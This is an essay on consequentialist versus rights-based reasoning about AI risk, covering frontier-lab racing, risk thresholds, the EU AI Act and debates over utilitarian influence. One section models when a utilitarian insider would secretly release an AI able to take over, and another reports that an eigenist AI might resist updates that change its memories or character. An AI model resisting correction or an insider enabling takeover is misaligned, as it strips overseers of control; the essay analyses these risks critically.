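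In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive defends the claim about lower total risk (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good practices, partly to attract staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. There is some evidence of copying. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and that such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU. Amodei admits that this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading speeds the field up.

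A rough calculation shows how much that tension matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of building the decisive system first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise a rival builds it, and the risk stays at 20%. The total risk is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, so joining helps. But if the extra competition raises the risk from rivals above about 24%, joining makes things worse. If the company has underestimated its own system's risk, and the true figure is 15%, that limit falls to about 22%, a difference too small for anyone to measure in estimates like these.

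The people who make the estimate also have a lot to gain from one answer. Several developers can each believe they are the careful one, and most of them must be wrong. Before February 2026, Anthropic had said it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, with a clause that let it relax if rivals did. Williams and Freund point out that using the clause would have given the company an incentive to argue it was adding little risk, even when it wasn't. The new policy drops the pause commitment but requires approval from the board and a separate trust for decisions that depend heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic also says it will disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, but outsiders still rely largely on the company's own account.

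The argument that rivals are racing can also be self-fulfilling. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies measure their own risk against what they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Even if the estimates are right, they may not settle whether to take part. Bernard Williams gave the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked that George is responsible for his own actions in a way he isn't for the other chemist's. Similarly, a thief can't excuse a burglary by saying that a rougher thief was on the way. The comparison with the careful company is weaker if the company really does prevent deaths, because the people it saves would have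 reason to be glad that it took part. Someone who believes in strict rights would still ask who authorised the company to put them at risk.

Cooperation is the option developers most often dismiss. The forum post *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* notes that a single lab has little power to pause AI globally unless it works with the other capable developers, and that many arguments go no further because people assume such coordination is infeasible. Williams and Freund say that if competition is the problem, Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but he still calls a halt to development infeasible and undesirable.

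In November 2026, Anthropic also slowed down on its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. This is a much weaker limit than a pause in development, since a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it. Still, a developer that can wait six weeks and remain competitive has options besides releasing now or leaving the field to reckless rivals.

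### A consequentialist's reasons to follow rules

A consequentialist can reject private calculations of this kind without believing in rights. One reason is that when several groups can each take a dangerous step, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. Suppose five companies could release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five agreed to release it only when a majority judged it safe, the chance would fall to about 6%. In practice, similar tests will make their mistakes correlated, but a company that finds itself more confident than its peers should suspect its own estimate first.

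Promises also have effects that are easy to miss in a single calculation. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the company's earlier commitments, and that breaking them made later cooperation harder between labs and with governments. People dispute how firm those commitments were. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a promise to delay "if needed" and finds it odd to read this as depending on whether rivals delay too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new policy with tying oneself to the mast, as Ulysses did because he knew that the Sirens would overcome his judgement when he most needed it.

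A rule that nobody will keep can do harm. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could trigger very costly protections or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund prefer honest weak commitments to strong ones that a company would break. A consequentialist could agree with them about companies and conclude that someone other than the companies should set the limits.

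### Fixed thresholds and case-by-case weighing

Many industries use risk thresholds, which set in advance the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues list several. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a UK nuclear plant, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, regulators often require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

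In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That is roughly 1 in 2,600 a year, four times the UK's upper limit. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is under that limit but about 50 times the broadly acceptable level. Because the UK figures apply to one plant and the forecasts to a whole industry, the comparison overstates the risk from any single company.

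The main advantage of a fixed threshold is that a company can't wait until it has seen its new model to decide that the risk is acceptable. The main weakness is that someone must estimate the risk, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step towards a disaster, so that none of them controls the final estimate.

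Because the estimates are so unreliable, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which define the abilities that trigger extra safeguards. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would raise the chance to 1 in 2,000, and that good safeguards would cut this to 1 in 20,000. Developers would then have to test for that ability and add those safeguards if they find it. They can run such a test, but few could defend an estimate of 1 in 2,000.

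At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in practice they have mostly used capability thresholds without stating the level of risk these are based on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because the company's references to "acceptable" risk were vague and left to its own discretion.

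Many developers now assess marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they use different baselines. If the baseline includes models already on sale, each release makes the next one look safer. Under a limit of 0.1 percentage points per release, twenty releases could each comply and together raise the total risk by two points. Anthropic has moved in the same direction, from promising to keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable to explaining, case by case, why the benefits justify the risk. A limit on total risk would prevent this accumulation, but only a government could divide that total among competitors.

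### Where the number comes from

A risk threshold that looks like a moral limit may come from an unstated cost-benefit calculation. Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators choose acceptable levels of risk. Some look at the risks people already take, such as driving, but people accept those because driving is useful. Most copy other industries and so inherit their trade-offs. US nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal when they set their goals. A few regulators do an explicit cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators, for instance, used company revenues to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships.

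Rights can determine much about a threshold without such a calculation. They can require that the limit apply to each person rather than to the average, that benefits to some people not justify a higher risk to others, and that developers meet the limit however much safety costs them. A regulator could also tie the limit to a natural risk that everyone already faces, such as asteroid strikes, without estimating what AI is worth.

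A numerical threshold itself probably can't be wholly free of cost-benefit reasoning. Anyone who rejects a limit of zero because it would ban driving has already considered its drawbacks, and so has anyone who picks one in a million over one in a billion because the stricter figure would stop all useful work. But a legislature can do that reasoning in public, once, for a whole class of cases. A company that later finds its new model unusually profitable then has no right to reopen the question.

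### Rights in the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. The private organisations include providers of public services and those that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe who may be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

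Suppose a welfare office wants software that flags possible fraud. It would save €20 million a year but wrongly stop payments to 300 families, who would lose €3,000 each. Their losses total €900,000, so the software easily passes a cost-benefit test. The assessment requires the office to record that these families would be affected, whether they are mostly single parents or migrants, and how they can get their money back. It doesn't limit how many families may be wrongly treated. Similarly, the act's risk management rules for high-risk systems require the remaining risk to be "judged acceptable" without specifying a level.

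Article 27 also applies to organisations that use AI for particular purposes, so it does little about a developer whose model might endanger everyone. The act comes closest to a side constraint in Article 5, which bans some practices outright. A city can't justify a prohibited social scoring system by showing that its benefits outweigh its harms. But Article 5 has exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

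## Should consequentialist reasoning drive AI safety priorities?

Even a funder that would never violate anyone's rights has to decide which AI risks to work on, and many critics dislike how funders now decide. Some say utilitarians set the field's priorities and would sacrifice humanity for a happier universe. Others say the focus on catastrophe takes attention away from people AI already harms. These claims need separate evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

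### Are the people who set priorities utilitarians?

Consequentialism is the majority view in effective altruism, the movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. When Rethink Charity surveyed 2,513 effective altruists in 2019, 80.7% identified with consequentialism, especially utilitarianism. In the movement's 2017 survey, according to the forum post *What about deontology*, over half of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism, and fewer than 4% chose deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Academic philosophers are much more divided. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, which cover about 1,800 philosophers polled in 2020, roughly 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, about as many as favoured deontology.

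People who choose "utilitarian" in a survey may not live by utilitarianism. When a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked colleagues similar questions, about a third of the 30 who replied called themselves very consequentialist. Many others leaned consequentialist when choosing projects but took a more mundane approach to daily life. Many were also keen on moral uncertainty, which means dividing one's confidence among several moral theories instead of acting on one.

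There is less evidence about alignment researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports spring 2024 surveys of about 125 of them and 250 effective altruists. Both groups cared little about tradition and a lot about compassion, and the researchers put more weight on liberty. A human rights lawyer might give the same answers, so the results don't show that any respondent is a utilitarian. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. But a comment on the post, citing larger samples, says highly engaged members do put those causes first, and they are presumably the most likely to run organisations.

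None of these surveys covers the people with the most control, such as major donors, company executives and ministers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, divides its money among worldviews, which a committed utilitarian might not do.

Forecasts may explain the field's priorities better than moral theory does. At one recent summit of people who work on AI safety, the median attendee put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. People who believe the risk is that high can want to reduce it without relying on a moral theory.

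### How many would accept extinction?

*Suicidal Compassion* uses Andrew Critch's personal estimate that 10% of AI professionals would accept replacement by morally superior AI. Critch (2024) explains a similar estimate in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt okay about causing human extinction to serve other goals.

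That range covers every motive. Critch's examples include selfishness, hatred of humanity, love for an AI partner and the belief that AIs are our children, but not a wish to maximise total welfare. *Suicidal Compassion* gives higher figures because it adds another 5% who would accept extinction on the grounds that AI will be fitter to survive. Critch may have changed his mind since 2024. Both estimates depend on who confided in one researcher, and someone can expect AIs to be morally better than us without being a utilitarian.

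Some people in the industry want AI to take over. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these people see a takeover as the natural next step in evolution. Utilitarians have no particular reason to share this belief about evolution.

### The "insider threat"

*Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary AI Frontiers published in September 2026, starts from utilitarian impartiality, under which AIs' pleasure counts as much as ours if they can feel. AIs might also feel far more pleasure than we can while using less energy. If the resources that support one person could run 1,000 AIs, each as happy as that person, then giving all resources to the AIs would maximize total welfare, leaving none for humans.

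Philosophers call a being that turns resources into welfare this efficiently a "utility monster", and have long used the idea as an objection to utilitarianism. According to the commentary, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave such beings a friendlier name, "super-beneficiaries", and described a compromise in which these beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

The commentary then describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control. Utilitarians at an AI company might see this as locking in a much worse future and secretly release an AI that could take over. The commentary therefore calls utilitarian influence in the industry a severe "insider threat". It suggests that the US government might block that influence once AI can do most AI research.

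Some effective altruists count a future without humans as a kind of survival. In an online debate about the long-term future, *Discussion Thread* defined "we" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, because most of the expected value was probably in worlds where digital minds flourish. So the commentary didn't invent the idea, but it has much less evidence that anyone would act on it. It mostly lists people's links to effective altruism, including who shared a house and who married whom, and concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction.

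People often accept a principle without accepting what it implies. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AIs. They find that all three endorse principles that could lead us to put human interests far below those of other beings, yet recommend fairly conservative policies. They count this against the books, but it is also a reason not to predict people's conduct from their principles.

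Alignment researchers' stated preferences don't fit the charge well either. More than 60% of those AE Studio surveyed supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But a utilitarian who hoped for happy AIs might also want a pause, since an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximise anyone's welfare.

### Would a utilitarian release the AI?

Suppose a utilitarian believes that a future run by happy AIs would be k times as good as one run by humans, and that a failed handover would leave nothing of value. If humans would otherwise keep control forever, she should release the AI when its chance of success is above 1/k. This threshold is about 33% if k is 3, but only one in a million if k is a million, which is the kind of reasoning the commentary warns about.

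But humans might share the future later, after learning whether AIs are conscious. If there is a 10% chance that they do so safely, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × k, and releasing the AI now is better only if its chance of success is above

0.1 + 0.9/k

The threshold is 40% if k is 3, and it never falls below 10%, however large k is. It depends on how open-minded the utilitarian thinks other people are. If she is sure that they will never share the future, the threshold falls back to 1/k.

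Moral uncertainty gives her another reason for restraint. Leaving humans 0.01% of resources would reduce the value of the future she hopes for by about a ten-thousandth. If she thinks there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that eliminating humanity would be as bad as losing that whole future, she should leave humans their share. AI Frontiers replies that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that a utilitarian forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. Some utilitarians would, but a secret release would wreck any trust between AI companies and the public, which utilitarians need if they want other people to cooperate with them.

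I think the commentary rightly warns about what one determined person inside an AI company could do. But testing employees' moral beliefs would be a poor defence. The commentary says that people who welcome replacement by fitter machines tend to keep quiet at work, and utilitarians could do the same. Requiring several people to approve any release of a powerful model would protect against a fanatical utilitarian, as well as a spy or someone who had taken a bribe.

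The commentary also objects that a worldview most of the public rejects should not guide a technology that affects everyone. This seems like its best point, and it would apply equally if the people in charge were all strict Kantians.

### Eigenism

The commentary recommends replacing utilitarianism with a theory by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes that we should care about others according to how closely they are connected to us. On this view, you should try to maximise the sum of c × w over everyone, where w is someone's welfare and c is their connectedness to you.

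Egoism and utilitarianism are extreme versions of this formula. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between. If your child has a connectedness of 0.1 and a stranger has 0.001, you should save your child over two strangers, but not over 101.

Your connectedness to someone depends on how much of the information that makes you who you are, such as memories, values and projects, also exists in them. Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of information among everyone who carries it. A memory that only you and your husband share therefore connects you to him much more than the English language does. If an AI makes 1,000 identical copies of itself, each gets a thousandth of the credit, and deleting 999 of them loses almost nothing because the remaining copy has the same information.

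Hendrycks applies this to public office with the example of a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels intense bliss. A utilitarian might approve the sale if the machine would be happy enough. An eigenist mayor would refuse, because the machine has no ties to the city. But the sale would also fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which usually counts only residents, so an official doesn't need a new moral theory to reject it.

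### Objections to Eigenism

Dividing credit also blocks the argument for replacing humanity with AIs, but it creates another problem. If n people carry a piece of information that is part of you, each gets 1/n of the credit, so that part of your concern depends on their average welfare. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues that Eigenism therefore has the same problems as maximising average welfare. The table uses invented welfare levels and considers only information that everyone shares.

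| Change | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion AIs at 1 replace a billion people at 90 | Rises from 90 billion to 100 trillion | Falls from 90 to 1 |
| A billion people at −50 join a billion at −100 | Falls from −100 billion to −150 billion | Rises from −100 to −75 |
| A billion people go from 80 to 90, and a billion more join them at 50 | Rises from 80 billion to 140 billion | Falls from 80 to 70 |

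The average gives the answer Hendrycks wants in the first row. In the second, creating a billion more miserable people counts as an improvement because they are slightly less miserable than everyone else. In the third, a change counts as bad even though everyone already alive is better off and the newcomers have good lives. Copies raise a similar problem. If someone is being tortured, making a million identical victims adds nothing to the loss measured for that person's pattern, because each copy counts a millionth as much.

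The blog post also objects that we should help our children for their own sake, not because they are partly us. If a stranger's child shared more of your mind than your own child did, Eigenism would imply that you should save the stranger's child instead. Hendrycks can reply that years of shared history make this unlikely, but a parent who has just adopted a baby has no such history with the child. Hendrycks also says that shared race gives us only negligible reasons for concern, whereas many people would say it gives none.

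The largest problem for AI policy is how little strangers count. By the blog post's calculation from the rough weights in Hendrycks's appendix, you matter about 360 billion times as much as a stranger abroad. If all 8 billion people alive were such strangers, together they would count for about 2% as much as you. Under these weights, you should let a disaster take 40 years from each of them rather than give up more than 11 months of your own life.

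Hendrycks calls the weights illustrative, and less extreme ones would avoid this result. If a stranger counted a millionth as much as you, 8 billion strangers together would count as much as 8,000 of you. But somebody has to justify those weights, and an AI executive who used the weights in the appendix would have little reason to protect farmers in Malawi.

Hendrycks hopes that AIs will care about people who share a long private history with them, and for that reason treats personalisation and privacy as safety features. An AI with deep ties to one user and hardly any to others might help that user cheat everyone else. Hendrycks also expects an eigenist AI to object less to being switched off, because other copies carry its pattern, but to strongly resist updates that erase its distinctive memories or change its core character. Developers might need to make such an update if they found that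 a model had learned to deceive them.

The objections don't vindicate utilitarianism, which still has to deal with utility monsters. But people have often disliked the conclusions of impartial reasoning. Impartiality would have required slave owners to free their slaves, so a conclusion isn't wrong just because it upsets the people in charge.

### Does the focus on catastrophe displace present harms?

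In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building human-level AI to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and link these to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people pursuing this goal build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of safety and benefit to humanity helps them escape accountability.

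We can't judge from the history whether advanced AI is dangerous, since people with bad ideas can still be right about a risk. Gebru and Torres make a stronger point about testing. Engineers can check whether a system that reads X-rays does its job, but nobody can list everything a general system might do. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, which someone who fears extinction could easily support.

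In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to consequentialist calculations of AI risk. Multiplying even a 1% chance of disaster by nearly endless future generations gives a number that no present harm can match, although the 1% is only a judgement. Harms to dignity or democracy tend to be left out because they are hard to quantify. Müller and Spielkamp add that the threat of superintelligence suits AI companies, because preparing for it doesn't endanger their current business.

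Counting only people now alive avoids having to count endless future generations, though the probabilities are still judgements. It also isn't clear that companies find a focus on catastrophic risk convenient, since a pause in development would cost them far more than an audit of hiring software.

Müller and Spielkamp also describe a path that forecasters may neglect. Violations of human rights could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. This is a good reason to take present harms more seriously, and expected value can show how much the effect might matter. To use invented figures, suppose cooperation between governments would cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5%, and present abuses make cooperation one percentage point less likely. Those abuses then add 0.05 percentage points to the risk, or 4 million expected deaths. An analyst who ignored this path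 would leave out part of the outcome.

### Evidence on attention, money and laws

Whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns is partly an empirical question. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that it could either reduce or increase the attention other concerns get. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI, attention to extinction risk leaves less for discrimination. But news about extinction risk might make people pay more attention to AI in general, and some of that could benefit work on discrimination.

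Häggström, whose own work is mostly on the safety side, cites two early studies. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in 2023, after two widely publicised open letters about extreme risks. ChatGPT's popularity and the release of GPT-4 could explain much of that growth. The other study, an experiment, found that people became more supportive of tackling the problems AI ethicists study after reading about AI safety concerns.

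*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), reports three larger online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

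This is good evidence against the claim that a frightening headline makes readers forget about biased software. But readers can worry more about several problems at once, whereas a foundation that gives $10 million to one project can't give the same money to another.

The experiments also don't measure what happens in a legislature. Müller and Spielkamp report that a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. If that office had time for only one AI bill, a bill on pathogens could displace one on hiring software, whatever voters thought. The placement shows that the funder had access, but not that a bill on present harms failed because of it. Testing that would require comparing what offices with and without such fellows worked on.

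The effect on funding depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, it might well spend the money on malaria or farm animals, and groups that investigate biased software would gain nothing. A government agency, by contrast, may have to choose between AI safety and research on biased software within a single budget.

The probability of an AI-caused extinction can be deeply uncertain without being small. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, an opinion piece from autumn 2026, argues that it makes more sense to worry about cybersecurity, privacy and human agency than about an extinction event whose probability and path are deeply uncertain. But these concerns overlap, since better cybersecurity can protect a hospital this year and keep thieves from stealing a dangerous model next year.

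### What counts as AI safety

Which research is called AI safety also affects who gets funding. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini start from a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They say many researchers and organisations use the term more narrowly. Some define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

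A narrow definition of AI safety can settle priorities before anyone has compared outcomes. Suppose an AI safety programme receives a proposal to study why a medical system misses tumours in Black patients. If its staff think safety means preventing catastrophe, they may reject the proposal without asking how many deaths it would prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the simple definition because under it funders must judge such work on its merits, alongside work on the risk of losing control of AI.

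A consequentialist should not treat a death from a missed tumour as less bad because it belongs to a different field. Specialised programmes still make practical sense, since an expert on bioweapons may be a poor judge of research on medical images. A broad definition of AI safety could also let a ministry claim that it was spending heavily on AI safety while spending nothing on preventing catastrophes. Publishing how much is spent on preventing each kind of harm would help with both problems.

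### Who gets protected if nobody counts

Müller and Spielkamp are open to quantitative methods and forecasting, provided that the analysis still takes justice and autonomy into account. AlgorithmWatch also develops tools for assessing effects on fundamental rights by systematically comparing and evaluating risks. So even these critics want some comparison of harms when priorities are set.

The best argument for comparing outcomes is that resources are limited, and the people who most need protection are often the least able to ask for it. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to investigate only one AI system this year. A photo app has made embarrassing fake portraits of 600 users, and 500 of them have complained. A benefits system has wrongly cut payments to 20,000 disabled people, but only ten have complained, because most of them don't know that software made the decision. If the regulator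 goes by complaints, it will investigate the app, whereas estimating how many people each system harms, and how badly, would lead it to investigate the benefits system.

People who would die in a future catastrophe can't complain about it beforehand, so they depend even more on someone estimating the risk. But comparing outcomes doesn't always favor work on catastrophic risk. Suppose a regulator could spend $10 million on audits of medical AI that would prevent 40 deaths. Research on catastrophic risk with the same budget would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 200 million to match that. This is a small reduction, but if the researchers can't explain how their work would reduce the risk at all, the regulator should pay for the audits.

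The regulator doesn't have to be a utilitarian to reason this way. If it refuses to estimate, it will still investigate one system and not the other, and the people it leaves unprotected will have no way to challenge the choice.
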